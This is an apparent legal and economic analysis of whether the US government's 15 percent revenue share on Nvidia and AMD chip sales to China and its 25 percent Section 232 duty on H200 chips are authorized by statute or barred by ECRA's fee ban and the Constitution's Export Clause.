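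The sums are small for a government that collects about $5 trillion a year, and the BIS staff who review applications do not keep the money. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, is more worried that a government acting as a company's business partner could adopt policies that favor that company over competitors, or interfere in business decisions. Companies might also use political influence to win exemptions that their rivals could not get.

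The expected revenue may not materialize. The Tax Policy Center cited one Wall Street estimate that the 15 percent arrangement would bring in about $2 billion, but Nvidia and AMD's reported 2025 sales would imply only about $66 million. By then the government had already accepted that companies could pay for approval.

A charge is also a weak way to limit military risk. If the government dropped the cap in the example and kept the 25 percent charge, the seller would export about 108,000 chips, only 13 percent fewer than with no restriction. A video game company and a weapons laboratory would owe the same amount per chip. Any protection against military use has to come from the license conditions and BIS's power to refuse a license.

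Buyers and sellers gain from avoiding the charge, and some ways of doing so are lawful. The Congressional Research Service notes that a manufacturer could avoid the import duty by making China-bound chips in the United States. A designer could also change a chip's specifications to fall outside the duty bands. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that taxes based on size thresholds encourage companies to restructure around the cutoff, and that taxes on data centers encourage them to move computing elsewhere.

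Renting chips abroad also avoids the duty, since nobody owes it on an H200 that goes directly from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia. BIS presented its November 2026 rule on such rentals as a security measure, but the rule also makes the main untaxed alternative harder to use. The rule is therefore weak evidence of how much the government cares about the revenue.

The Tax Policy Center expects a charge to increase smuggling and sales through middlemen, much as companies avoided the 2018 tariffs on China by shipping goods through Vietnam. The numerical example suggests that the cap on sales matters more than the charge. A smuggler who buys a chip elsewhere for $22,500 and sells it in China for just under $30,000 earns almost $7,500, with or without the charge. The charge adds to the smuggler's margin only if it raises the price in China, which happens when no cap limits sales. Even licenses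 with a charge should reduce smuggling compared with a total ban, because lawful chips compete with smuggled ones.

After the charge, the seller keeps $22,500 from each licensed sale to China. If a buyer in another country also pays $22,500, the seller no longer earns more by selling to China under license. It then has less financial reason to ask whether that buyer will pass the chips on to China, so BIS has to rely more on the threat of penalties.

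## Does any statute authorize the charge?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, so officials need a statute to collect money from a company. The authority to refuse an export license does not automatically include the authority to charge for one. The Trump administration has not publicly named a statute for the 15 percent arrangement, and it relies on Section 232 for the 25 percent duty. ECRA's ban on license fees may bar both charges.

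### The ban on license fees

Section 4815(c) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application or of other authorizations and requests under BIS's regulations. BIS therefore cannot charge a data center operator that applies for validated end-user status or a company that asks how to classify a chip. ECRA's predecessor, the Export Administration Act, banned fees only for submitting and processing license applications.

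Congress did not define "fee" in ECRA. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision that interprets the ban, so arguments about what it covers depend on its wording and purpose.

### Is a share of revenue a fee?

*Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) argues that the 15 percent charge was tied to the export licenses, because it applied to the same sales that the licenses authorized. Trump's account supports this. He said that if he was going to approve the sales, he wanted Nvidia's chief executive "to pay us as a country something".

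The government could answer that Congress meant to ban only application fees. "Submission", "processing" and "consideration" describe handling an application, and the list does not include granting a license. Nvidia owed nothing for applying and would have owed nothing if it had sold no chips.

This reading would oddly bar BIS from charging $50 to open a file but let it charge $4,500 to approve the export of a $30,000 chip. Considering an application also ends in a decision, so it is hard to separate a payment for a favorable decision from the consideration. Dong's reading fits the purpose of the ban better, though no court has tested it.

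Even if the government wins this argument and no ban applies, it still needs a statute that authorizes the charge. Section 4815 sets up the licensing procedure to carry out ECRA's policy, which includes restricting exports that could add significantly to another country's military potential. Officials must also refuse a license if the export would do significant harm to the American defense industrial base. Raising revenue is not one of the statute's stated aims. BIS can attach conditions to a license, but a payment to the Treasury does not reduce a military risk the way a condition on who may use a chip does.

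### Does it matter that the companies agreed?

Section 4815(c) has no exception for companies that agree to pay, as Nvidia and AMD did with the 15 percent. The government might still describe the money as a voluntary contribution or a contract term. Federal law allows some gifts, such as donations to the Treasury toward paying off the public debt, but a company that pays to get a license is not making a gift in the ordinary sense. Like most people who pay a fee, it agrees to pay because it wants what it gets in return.

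British courts decided a closely similar case, *Attorney-General v Wilts United Dairies*, after the First World War. The Food Controller, a wartime official, had licensed a dairy company to buy milk on condition that it paid two pence a gallon. The company agreed but later refused to pay. The Court of Appeal in 1921 and the House of Lords in 1922 held that the charge was a tax Parliament had never authorized, and that the company's agreement did not make it lawful. The case does not bind American courts, but the United States also reserves taxation to the legislature.

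The agreement matters more in practice than in law. A company that prefers paying to losing the Chinese market has little reason to sue.

### What arms exporters pay

Congress has authorized fees in the other main system of export controls. Section 2778 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires anyone in the business of manufacturing, exporting or importing listed defense articles to register with the government and pay a fee. The State Department sets the amount by regulation. It raised the lowest annual fee to $3,000 in January 2025, and companies that obtain many approvals pay more.

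Congress also limited how the department can spend the fees it keeps. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a customs reference site, money credited to the department's account may pay only for work on defense trade controls, including computer systems, compliance audits and contractors who help evaluate license applications.

| | Arms registration fee | 15 percent arrangement | 25 percent duty |
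|---|---|---|---|
| Statute cited | Section 2778 of Title 22 | None published | Section 232 |
| How the government sets the amount | By regulation | By negotiation | By proclamation |
| Basis of the amount | A fixed sum, higher for companies with many approvals | Revenue from China | Customs value |
| Use of the money | Defense trade controls | Not published | General government revenue |

Congress wrote the fee for weapons into the statute but banned fees for dual-use goods. This weakens any claim that a power to license implies a power to charge.

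### The general law of agency fees

Many federal agencies charge for their services under the Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952. The act lets an agency set a fair charge for "a service or thing of value" that it provides. The leading case on its limits is *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974).

The Federal Communications Commission had charged cable television companies 30 cents a year per subscriber to recover the cost of regulating them. The act required agencies to weigh several factors, including the value to the recipient and the public interest served. The Supreme Court saw a constitutional problem in the public interest factor. In its view, a fee pays for a benefit that the payer receives and the rest of society does not, such as permission to run a broadcast station, while a charge set to serve the public interest is closer to a tax. The Court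 read the act to allow only fees and sent the case back for the commission to recalculate.

Dong concludes that the 15 percent charge is a tax by this test, because Trump presented it as revenue for the country and did not try to match it to BIS's costs. BIS does roughly the same work on an order for 10,000 chips as on an order for 1,000, but 15 percent of the revenue from the larger order is ten times as much.

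Lower courts applying the decision have tied fees to the cost of the agency's service, and have not let agencies take a share of what the payer earns with a license. These rulings would count against the government if it cited the decision to argue that 15 percent is modest relative to the license's value, even though permission to sell in China may be worth thousands of dollars a chip to Nvidia.

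The 1952 act would not authorize the charge in any case. It requires an agency to set its charges by regulation, and BIS issued no such regulation. It also leaves in place any law that prohibits a charge, as ECRA does.

Dong calls the 15 percent charge both an illegal fee and an unauthorized tax. These claims are in tension, because a narrow definition of "fee" would weaken the first but strengthen the second. Section 4815(c) prohibits the payment if it is a fee, and if it is too large to be a fee, the government needs a statute that authorizes a tax.

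### Is the 25 percent duty connected with a license?

The government does cite a statute for the duty, Section 232. The importer pays the duty to Customs and Border Protection, and BIS charges nothing. Whether ECRA's ban covers the duty depends mainly on the words "in connection with".

The ban rules out fees without naming BIS or any other collector, so it could apply to another agency. The Congressional Research Service says the ban arguably covers a charge under a different statute if the charge relates to an ECRA license. Dong goes further and calls the separation of the duty from the license "formal, not functional". On this view, the government only moved the collection point from the licensing office to the customs entry.

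The facts point in both directions:

- Trump announced the sales and the 25 percent together, and the license rule and the duty took effect on the same day.
- An applicant that wants case-by-case review must have its chips tested in the United States, so a seller with a Taiwanese supplier has to import them.
- The duty applies to an imported H200 even if BIS later refuses the license, or if the chip goes on to Germany and needs no license.
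- A chip that a company makes in the United States can go to China under a license without any duty.
- A licensed H100 also escapes the duty, because its memory is too slow for either of the performance bands.

The last three facts show that a company can owe the duty without a license, or hold a license without owing the duty. That would matter if the ban covered only charges that always accompany a license, but "in connection with" usually has a broader meaning. For the H200, the chip at the center of the policy, the January rule makes the import necessary, and the import triggers the duty. A court that looked at how the two measures work together would probably find a connection.

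A court would then have to decide whether a customs duty is a "fee". Congress used "duty" in its tariff statutes and "fee" in ECRA, and judges usually assume that different words have different meanings. This may be the government's best answer to section 4815(c), though it works only if Section 232 authorizes the duty. It is much better than any argument available for the 15 percent charge.

### What Section 232 requires

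Before the President can restrict imports under Section 232, the Secretary of Commerce must investigate, in consultation with the Secretary of Defense, and report within 270 days. The President can act only if the Secretary finds that an article is being imported in quantities or under circumstances that threaten national security. The President may then "adjust the imports" of the article and its derivatives so that they no longer pose the threat. The law sets no maximum rate or expiry date.

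The semiconductor investigation, which ran from April to December 2025, met the time limit. Section 232 also requires the department to publish the report in the Federal Register but sets no deadline for publication. The Congressional Research Service could not find a public copy in March 2026, so outsiders had only the proclamation's summary of the evidence.

According to the summary in the Federal Register, the Secretary concluded that importing AI chips threatens national security when the imports do "not contribute to the buildout of the United States technology supply chain". This finding fits the design of the duty, since a chip that goes to China adds nothing to an American data center. But failing to help the American supply chain is different from harming it, and the summary does not explain how a chip that is briefly in a testing laboratory does any harm.

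### Algonquin and the fees on imported oil

Section 232 does not expressly list tariffs among the President's options, but the Supreme Court held in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG, Inc.* (1976) that he may charge importers under it.

Since 1973, oil importers had needed a license and paid a fee for it. In 1975, President Ford announced he would raise the fee by up to $3 a barrel because he believed American dependence on foreign oil threatened national security. A group of states and utilities sued, arguing that Section 232 allowed direct limits such as quotas, but not charges.

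The Court unanimously rejected the argument. A quota limits the quantity of imports and a fee raises their price, and both act directly on imports. The Court also said its holding was limited and did not extend to every measure that might have a remote effect on imports.

*Algonquin* is less similar to the chip case than the phrase "license fee" suggests. Ford charged fees for licenses to import oil, most of which Americans would use, because he wanted them to import less. Nvidia needs a license to export, and its chips enter the country because of the government's own testing rule. The decision establishes that a charge can be a lawful way to adjust imports, but not that every charge on an import adjusts imports.

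### What Learning Resources means for export licenses

In February 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, in which small businesses and 12 states challenged tariffs Trump had imposed under IEEPA, the main sanctions statute. The government relied on the President's power under that act to "regulate" importation. The Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

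The government has not relied on IEEPA for the chip charges, but the majority's reasoning about that statute bears on them. IEEPA lets the President "regulate" both "importation" and "exportation". If regulating included taxing, the President could tax exports as well as imports, but the Constitution forbids export taxes. The majority treated this as a reason to read "regulate" as not including a power to tax. The government could not identify any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. It conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it.

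Officials defending a license charge are likely to argue that the power to forbid a sale includes the lesser power to allow it for a fee. The government made a similar argument for tariffs, calling them less extreme than an import ban. The majority answered that a tariff, even if less severe than a ban, needs its own authorization because raising revenue is a separate power. Six justices found no revenue power in IEEPA, even though it lets the President act through licenses.

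The Court did not interpret ECRA, and the government could point out that ECRA lets BIS take any other action necessary to carry out the act. Similarly broad language helped the government in *Algonquin*, where Section 232 let the President take whatever action he considered necessary to adjust imports. But the Supreme Court explained in *Learning Resources* that a neighboring provision of Section 232 refers to duties, which makes it natural to include them among the President's options. ECRA's nearby provision on charges prohibits them.

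Only three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress for powers of great economic and political significance. They stressed that the tariffs involved trillions of dollars. The 15 percent arrangement would have brought in about $66 million on the companies' reported 2025 sales, so a challenger might struggle to show comparable significance. But the majority's reading of "regulate" does not depend on the amount.

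The decision helps both defenders and challengers of the 25 percent duty. The justices contrasted IEEPA with Section 232 and did not overrule *Algonquin*, so the President can still impose tariffs under Section 232. They also declined to extend *Algonquin*, which may make courts less willing to accept unusual uses of Section 232.

The government has few good substitutes. After the decision, it defended a general 10 percent tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. A divided panel of the Court of International Trade struck that tariff down on May 7, 2026, according to Skadden's *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs* (2026), and the government appealed. Even if the government wins, Section 122 could not support an open-ended 25 percent duty on chips, because it caps tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days.

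### Does the duty adjust imports?

Trump based the duty on American dependence on foreign chips, but he exempted nearly all the chips that Americans use. The law firm White & Case's alert *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the covered products as "not intended for use in the United States". Dong argues that in practice the duty applies only to chips bound for China, and that these enter the United States only because the administration requires it.

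The Congressional Research Service raises the objection that the government may be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when Section 232 allows it to impose tariffs to adjust imports. Trump announced the 25 percent charge before the Secretary sent him the report, which supports the objection.

The government can say that the duty applies to some chips imported for domestic use, so the claim that it applies to none is slightly too strong. The data center exemption in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* covers only sites above 100 megawatts. A large bank that put H200s in a 20-megawatt site for ordinary business use might not qualify for that exemption or any other. Such imports are probably few, and the proclamation lets the Secretary of Commerce exempt more uses.

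The government's other argument is that the duty gives companies a reason to make their chips in the United States. Nvidia would owe no duty on China-bound H200s that it produced entirely in the United States, which would save it $4,500 a chip at a customs value of $18,000. More export orders could help an American plant cover its fixed costs and stay available to American customers in a crisis. Trump listed domestic manufacturing first among the ways the duty would address the threat.

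This economic argument is possible but weak. A leading chip plant costs more than $10 billion and takes years to build. Even on generous assumptions, the duty on Nvidia's licensed sales in its best reported quarter came to about $600 million, and the company stopped shipping the chips soon afterward. Few companies would move production for a market that either Washington or Beijing can close at any time. The duty gives companies a somewhat better reason to use existing capacity in the United States, provided the packaging is also done there. A chip sent to Taiwan for packaging would still have to come back for testing.

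A court might not examine the economics this closely. Judges have usually given presidents considerable deference under Section 232, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most tariff cases, upheld several of Trump's first-term steel duties. The Congressional Research Service notes that this deference may be weaker since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. But a judge could still accept the President's prediction that a duty will encourage domestic production, since that is a policy judgment rather than an interpretation of the statute.

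#### A wider tariff could change the answer

The proclamation presents the duty as the first phase of a larger plan. The Secretary of Commerce was to update Trump by July 1, 2026 on the market for data center chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the duty. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reported in late August that the Commerce Department had not published the update.

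If Trump ended the data center exemption, the duty would apply to a large volume of chips that stay in the United States, which would make it much easier to defend as a measure to reduce dependence on imports. But Stan cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The group has an interest in keeping the exemption, but even a fraction of that cost would far exceed what the government has earned from sales to China.

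Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on September 2 that the administration was working on a "targeted" semiconductor tariff. Companies that produce in the United States would be exempt, and those that do not build there should expect to pay it, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Such a tariff would fit the purpose of Section 232 better than the January duty does. The separate objection under ECRA would remain if H200s for China still had to pass through the United States to qualify for a license.

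### Why the government does not refund the duty

Congress has allowed refunds of duties on re-exported goods since its first tariff act in 1789, because a tariff is meant to affect the domestic market and exported goods do not compete there. The modern refund, called drawback, usually returns 99 percent of the duty.

The duty on an H200 with a customs value of $18,000 is $4,500. With ordinary drawback, Nvidia would get back $4,455 when it shipped the chip to Shanghai, and the government would keep $45. The charge on sales to China therefore depends on clause 6 of the proclamation, which rules out drawback.

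Before Trump applied this restriction to chips, it already applied to cars. World Trade Scanner's *CBP Issues Updated Entry Filing Guidance on Replacement Duties* (2025) reproduces customs instructions under which Section 232 duties on cars do not qualify for drawback. An importer pays 15 percent on a Japanese car, made up of a 2.5 percent ordinary duty and a 12.5 percent Section 232 duty. If the importer later exports a $40,000 car, it can claim a refund of the $1,000 of ordinary duty but not the $5,000 of Section 232 duty.

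The government can thus describe clause 6 as standard drafting, but its effect on chips is unusual. The loss of drawback affects few imported cars, because most stay in the country, but it affects most H200s that owe the duty, because they are leaving. Refusing the refund also does little to reduce American dependence on foreign chips, since the chips leave the country either way, which supports the view that the duty is a charge for access to China.

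Besides drawback, customs law has another rule for goods that stay briefly. Chapter 98 of the American tariff schedule lets importers bring in some articles for testing without paying duty if they post a bond and export the articles within a year. Guidance from U.S. Customs and Border Protection leaves chapter 98 available for covered chips on its usual terms, but one of those terms excludes goods "imported for sale", which may disqualify an H200 that already has a buyer in Shanghai. Nvidia has told investors that any H200 it ships under the program will be subject to the duty, so it does not appear to be counting on this exception.

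## Is the charge a tax on exports that the US Constitution forbids?

Congress could repeal the ban on license fees or widen Section 232, but it could not authorize a tax on exports, because the Export Clause in Article I, Section 9 of the Constitution forbids it: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State."

Fortune (2025) reported that legal experts raised the Export Clause within days of the August 2025 deal. The Tax Policy Center observed that neither the companies nor the administration called the 15 percent charge a tax, and thought the clause might be the most important reason for avoiding the word. Avoiding it gives little protection, because courts look at what a charge does.

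### Why the Constitution bans export taxes

At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, Alexander Hamilton proposed that the federal government should be able to tax exports. The southern states exported the most, and their delegates feared that a northern majority in Congress would tax them heavily. Judge Ho (2022), in *Trafigura Trading LLC versus United States of America*, describes the resulting bargain, in which the South got a ban on export taxes and Congress could regulate commerce by a simple majority.

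The delegates also rejected two weaker versions of the ban. One would have allowed export taxes if two thirds of each house approved. The other would have banned export taxes meant to raise revenue but allowed those meant to regulate trade. Because the delegates rejected this exception for regulating trade, officials would have difficulty defending a chip charge as a way to manage trade with China.

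### From tobacco stamps to cargo insurance

The Supreme Court reviewed the earlier cases in *United States v. International Business Machines Corp.* (*IBM*, 1996). One of them, *Pace v. Burgess* (1876), concerned a tobacco tax that exempted exports. To prevent fraud, Congress required a stamp on each export package, which cost 25 cents and later 10. A manufacturer argued that the price of the stamp was an export tax. The Court upheld the charge as payment for a service because it was not excessive and did not depend on the quantity or value of the tobacco in the package.

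In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Court said that the clause covers duties on goods "by reason or because of their exportation or intended exportation", as well as duties on goods already on their way abroad. The clause does not exempt exporters from ordinary taxes. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), a company that made "filled cheese" (cheese in which another fat replaces the milk fat) under a contract for export still owed the tax that applied to all such cheese.

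Congress could not avoid the clause by taxing export paperwork. In *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), the Supreme Court struck down a stamp tax on export bills of lading, the documents a carrier issues for cargo, because it considered this a tax on the goods themselves. The Court wrote that exports should be free "from any governmental burden".

The tax in *Thames & Mersey* (1915) fell on marine insurance policies and did not single out exports. The Court still barred the government from applying it to export cargo, because insurance during the voyage was "one of the necessities of exportation". It reached the same result for contracts to hire ships in *United States v. Hvoslef*, decided the same year.

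In *Peck v. Lowe* (1918), the Supreme Court refused to exempt a company's export earnings from the federal tax on net income. The Court reasoned that the tax applied to income generally and did not fall on goods being exported or on any part of the export process.

In *Spalding v. Edwards* (1923), a dispute over a tax on sales of baseball equipment, the Court held that exportation began when the seller delivered the goods to the export carrier. The sale took place at that moment, so the government could not tax it.

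### IBM and the harbor tax

IBM made products in the United States and shipped them to its foreign subsidiaries, which often insured the shipments with foreign companies. The federal government taxed the premiums. It conceded that the tax was unlawful under *Thames & Mersey* but asked the Court to overrule that case and allow taxes that treat exports like other goods. The Court refused by six votes to two, holding that a tax on goods on their way abroad is unconstitutional even if it applies equally to other goods.

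Two years later, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp* (1998), the government defended the Harbor Maintenance Tax before the Supreme Court as a user fee. A shoe company had paid the tax, which was 0.125 percent of the value of cargo passing through American ports and went into a fund for harbor maintenance and development. The government used this defense because, after *IBM*, it could no longer argue that the tax was lawful because it applied equally to imports and domestic cargo.

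The Court unanimously disagreed. A ship's use of a harbor depends on its size, how long it stays and whether it needs a dredged channel. A small ship full of watches could owe more than a large one full of gravel, even though the large ship cost the harbor more. The Court still allowed user fees on exporters if the fee fairly matches their use of the service.

### The oil charge in Trafigura

The trading company Trafigura exported about 50 million barrels of American crude oil between 2014 and 2017, and paid more than $4 million under a federal charge of 8 or 9 cents a barrel. The money went to an oil spill fund, which limited what companies had to pay for cleaning up a spill but also supported pollution research and university grants.

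In 2022, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that the oil charge was unconstitutional when applied to exports. Judge James Ho considered whether the charge depended on the quantity or value of the oil, and whether it fairly matched the government services that exporters used. He found that the charge rose with every barrel and that much of the money paid for work that benefited society in general.

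Judge James Graves dissented. He compared the charge on each barrel to the stamp on each package in *Pace*, where more packages also meant more stamps. Ho's opinion is not binding precedent because the third judge agreed only with the result. The Department of Justice (2022) told Congress that it disagreed with parts of the ruling and would defend the oil charge in other circuits, but it did not ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

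This disagreement is less important for chips than it seems, because Graves's reasoning would not justify either chip charge. He stressed that the oil charge did not depend on the oil's value, whereas the harbor tax depended on the value of the cargo. Both chip charges are percentages of value.

Taken together, the cases support four rules:

- The government cannot tax goods because someone is exporting them or intends to, even if it collects the money early.
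- Once goods are on their way abroad, the government cannot apply even a general tax to them, or to something closely tied to exporting them, such as cargo insurance.
- A general tax is lawful if it applies before exportation begins, even to goods made for export.
- A charge for a government service is lawful if it fairly matches the exporter's use of that service.

### The 15 percent if the chips had left from California

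The 15 percent charge would almost certainly have been an unconstitutional export tax if Nvidia had shipped its H20s to China from California and the government had simply imposed the charge. Nvidia owed it only on sales to China, so it applied because of the export.

*Peck* would not help the government, because the tax in that case applied to net income generally, while the 15 percent charge applied to gross revenue from one product in one foreign market. Nvidia would have owed the charge even if it had sold its H20s at a loss.

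The charge does not match a service either. On goods worth $30,000, the harbor tax was $37.50. A 15 percent share of the same amount is $4,500, which is 120 times as much, and BIS normally reviews license applications without charge. In an argument published by the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin also concludes that the payment is an export tax and not a user fee.

A more ambitious defense is that the license itself is the benefit the company pays for. The tobacco exporter in *Pace* likewise paid for relief from a burden that the government had created. In *United States v. Sperry Corp.* (1989), the Court even accepted a percentage charge as a user fee, when the government kept 1.5 percent of awards from a tribunal that settled claims between the United States and Iran.

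But the Supreme Court declined to apply *Sperry* to exports, because that case involved a less restrictive part of the Constitution. The stamp in *Pace* also cost the same whether the tax exemption was worth one dollar or a hundred. And if permission to sell abroad counted as a service, Congress could require a license for any export and call the tax a fee. Ho made a similar objection to Graves's suggestion, in dissent, that oil exporters were paying to use the country's natural resources.

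### Are chips shipped from Taiwan "exported from any State"?

The government's best defense of the 15 percent charge is that the Export Clause does not cover chips shipped from abroad. An H20 that goes directly from Taiwan to Shanghai never leaves a US state, and BIS would call the shipment a reexport. Dong acknowledges that some cases suggest the clause covers only goods shipped from US soil, though the Supreme Court has not directly decided this.

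A sale can need an export license and still fall outside the Export Clause. A challenger could object that the government is treating the same sale as both American and foreign, which seems unfair, but the two rules have different sources. Congress decided how far export licensing should reach, and licensing can cover goods that have never been in the United States. The Export Clause applies only to articles exported "from any State".

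Challengers could also point to *Fairbank* and *Thames & Mersey*, where the Court judged taxes on documents by their effect on exporting. But those cases concerned exports from the United States. To apply them to chips flown from Taipei to Shanghai, a judge would have to give the words "from any State" very little meaning.

If all the chips shipped directly from Taiwan, the Export Clause probably does not prohibit the 15 percent charge, though the charge would still lack a statute to authorize it. If some of the H20s or AMD's MI308s left from the United States, the clause would apply to those shipments, and the government would need another defense.

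### Can a company agree to an export tax?

Another defense could be that the government did not "lay" a tax, because Nvidia and AMD agreed to the 15 percent in negotiations. A company does not give up a constitutional claim just by paying. IBM, United States Shoe and Trafigura all paid and then sued for refunds. But they paid because statutes required it, whereas Nvidia's chief executive negotiated the rate down from 20 percent.

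The government could rely on *Nufarm*, a customs dispute over chemicals that a company had imported under a program that postponed the duty. Judge Wallach's opinion for the trade court records the view that the program's requirements were "permissible conditions" on companies that used it. The government could describe a payment attached to an export license in the same way. But Nufarm could have paid the duty at the border without using the program, whereas Nvidia's only alternative was to stop selling the chips in China.

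The larger problem with relying on a company's consent is that the Export Clause limits the government's powers. In *IBM*, the Supreme Court read the clause as completely denying Congress the power to tax exports. A company can give up its own money, but it cannot give the government a power that the Constitution withholds. The clause's history supports this reading, since the southern delegates wanted to protect whole state economies and would not have left the matter to individual merchants.

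American courts also limit when the government can make people give up constitutional protections in return for a benefit, even one it could lawfully refuse. If a company's consent were enough to make the charge constitutional, officials could tax any export that needs a license by approving only companies that agreed to pay.

Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, considered the government's share of H20 sales illegal, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026). This is a secondhand account from a political opponent of the administration. If it is accurate, the payment looks less like a gift, but a company can willingly accept a deal that its lawyers think is unlawful.

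### Does the clause bind the President?

The President set the 15 percent charge without a vote in Congress. Clark Packard, a trade researcher at the Cato Institute, told Reason (2025) that the clause prohibits Congress from taxing exports, but that the President was levying this tax. He added that any tax imposed by a president raises more basic questions about the separation of powers.

The wording of the Export Clause does not support an exception for the President. The clause does not name any branch of government, whereas Section 10 of the same article, on state taxes, begins "No State shall". Courts usually discuss the Export Clause as a limit on Congress because Congress passed the taxes in the cases before them.

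Congress cannot delegate to the President a power to tax exports, because it does not have that power itself. Without a statute, the President has no general power to tax. When the Supreme Court relied on the ban on export taxes in *Learning Resources*, it assumed that the ban applies to a president who acts under a statute.

Supporters of the charge would do better to argue that the President made a bargain under his authority over export licenses rather than imposing a tax. The question would then again be whether a company can consent to it.

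### The 25 percent and the duty on imports

The H200s in the 25 percent arrangement are tested in an American laboratory and then shipped abroad from the United States. Because the chips enter the country first, the government can tax them as imports under Section 232, but it can't defend the charge by arguing that they never ship from American soil. Global Trade Alert, which tracks government trade measures, argues that the administration needed a way to collect the money without calling it an export tax, and used the testing rule to do so.

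The government's main defense is that the charge is a tax on importing the chip. The closest precedent is Judge Rader's 2008 appeals decision in *Nufarm America's, Inc. v. United States*. Nufarm had imported chemicals from Australia and the Netherlands, made them into herbicides and exported the herbicides to Canada. It used a program that postponed the import duty, so customs collected the duty only when the herbicides left the country. Nufarm argued that this made the duty an export tax.

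The Federal Circuit upheld the charge on the chemicals as an import duty. Liability arose when they entered the country, and customs based the amount on their condition at that time. Collecting the duty later did not make it an export tax. The H200 duty is easier to defend on timing because the importer owes it when the chip arrives.

The precedent may also protect the refusal to refund the duty. In their brief in *Nufarm America's Inc. v. United States*, the government's lawyers, Garre, Katsas and colleagues, argued that Congress does not have to refund a lawful import duty when the owner later exports the goods. If that is right, refusing a refund does not by itself violate the Export Clause, though it is still evidence of the duty's purpose.

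But the cases differ in other ways:

| | Nufarm's chemicals | An H200 bound for Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the country | Herbicides made from the chemicals | The same chip that arrived |
| Why the goods came to the United States | The company chose to process them there | BIS requires testing there for case-by-case review |
| Treatment of the same goods for domestic use | Importers owed the ordinary duty | Exempt for most uses |
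| Relief from the duty after export | Available up to the duty Canada charged, which was zero | None |

### Does the duty single out exports?

The exemptions are the biggest problem for the government. Suppose a company imports two identical H200s together, one for a large data center in Virginia and one for Shanghai. It owes no duty on the first and 25 percent of the customs value on the second. In *Cornell*, the Court allowed ordinary taxes on goods meant for export because they applied to "all property similarly situated". That reasoning is hard to apply to a duty that exempts an identical chip bound for Virginia.

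The government can reply that clause 3 of the proclamation, as published in the Federal Register, does not mention exports and bases the exemptions on how the chips will be used. The Congressional Research Service adds that the duty may only partly overlap with the exports, since some domestic users might owe the duty and American-made chips would not be subject to it.

Both exceptions would help the government's case more if they happened often. A few chips in small American data centers would not change the duty's main effect, and the possibility of making an H200 entirely in the United States helps little if nobody does it. The duty also applies to chips passing through on their way to Germany, but that does not help the government either, because the clause protects exports to every country.

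### Has exportation already begun when the chip arrives?

If the H200 is already on its way to China when it lands in the United States, the duty would be unconstitutional even if it applied equally to every chip. Under *Spalding*, the government can argue that exportation begins only when Nvidia hands the tested chip to a carrier for the flight to China. On that view, the chip is still an import until then, because it has yet to be tested and might fail or go to another customer.

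A challenger would argue that the chip makes a single journey from Taiwan to Shanghai, with a compulsory stop in the United States. The license application must include a purchase order, so the chip may already have a named Chinese buyer when it arrives. In *Nufarm*, Garre and colleagues stressed that the exported herbicide did not yet exist when the duty attached to the chemicals used to make it. The H200 that leaves the laboratory, by contrast, already existed when the importer paid the charge.

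Dong compares the duty with the insurance tax in *Thames & Mersey*. On this view, the import that the testing rule requires is as necessary to exporting the chip as insurance was to exporting cargo by sea. But an import duty ordinarily has a purpose separate from exporting, and such a purpose is harder to find in a tax on insurance for export cargo.

### A charge for testing

The 25 percent charge would probably also be hard to defend as a user fee that the importer pays for the required security testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that a charge based on value is unlikely to qualify as a user fee, and that the administration does not appear to have called it one. An independent laboratory does the testing, and the duty goes into general government revenue.

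A fixed charge that covered the government's cost of checking each shipment would be much more likely to be constitutional under *Pace*. But if BIS charged it for processing a license, ECRA's ban on fees would apply.

On the published facts, challengers have the better argument on whether the 25 percent duty works as a tax on exports. But the closer precedent, *Nufarm*, favors the government and binds the Court of International Trade, which normally hears tariff disputes. Challengers there would have to convince the judges that the H200 duty is different. They have a serious case that it is, because the duty has exemptions and the chips must be imported into the United States.

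### Facts a court would need

Judges could decide some of these questions from the text of the Constitution and the proclamation, but others depend on facts that the government and the companies have not made public.

| Fact | Why it could change the result |
|---|---|
| Where the H20s and MI308s were shipped from | The clause would cover shipments that left from the United States |
| What officials told the companies about the 15 percent | A threat to refuse licenses would undermine the claim that payment was voluntary |
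| Whether Nvidia or AMD paid | A company cannot recover money it never paid |
| How many duty-paying H200s stayed in the United States | A large share would make the duty look like a general tax on imports |
| Whether each H200 had a Chinese buyer on arrival | A firm order would support the claim that exportation had begun |
| Why testing had to take place in the United States | If a laboratory in Taiwan could do it equally well, the import would look like a way to collect the money |

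Members of Congress are already investigating. Common Dreams' *Top Democrats Launch Congressional Probe Into Trump-Nvidia ‘Scheme’* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal accused the administration of trying to "mask an unconstitutional export tax as a national security tariff action". In December, Shilov's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* (2026) reported a similar accusation by Meeks, who also said that Nvidia used a workaround for the H200. Records showing that officials chose the import route to get around the Export Clause would help a challenger, but a court would still have to decide whether the duty operates as an export tax.

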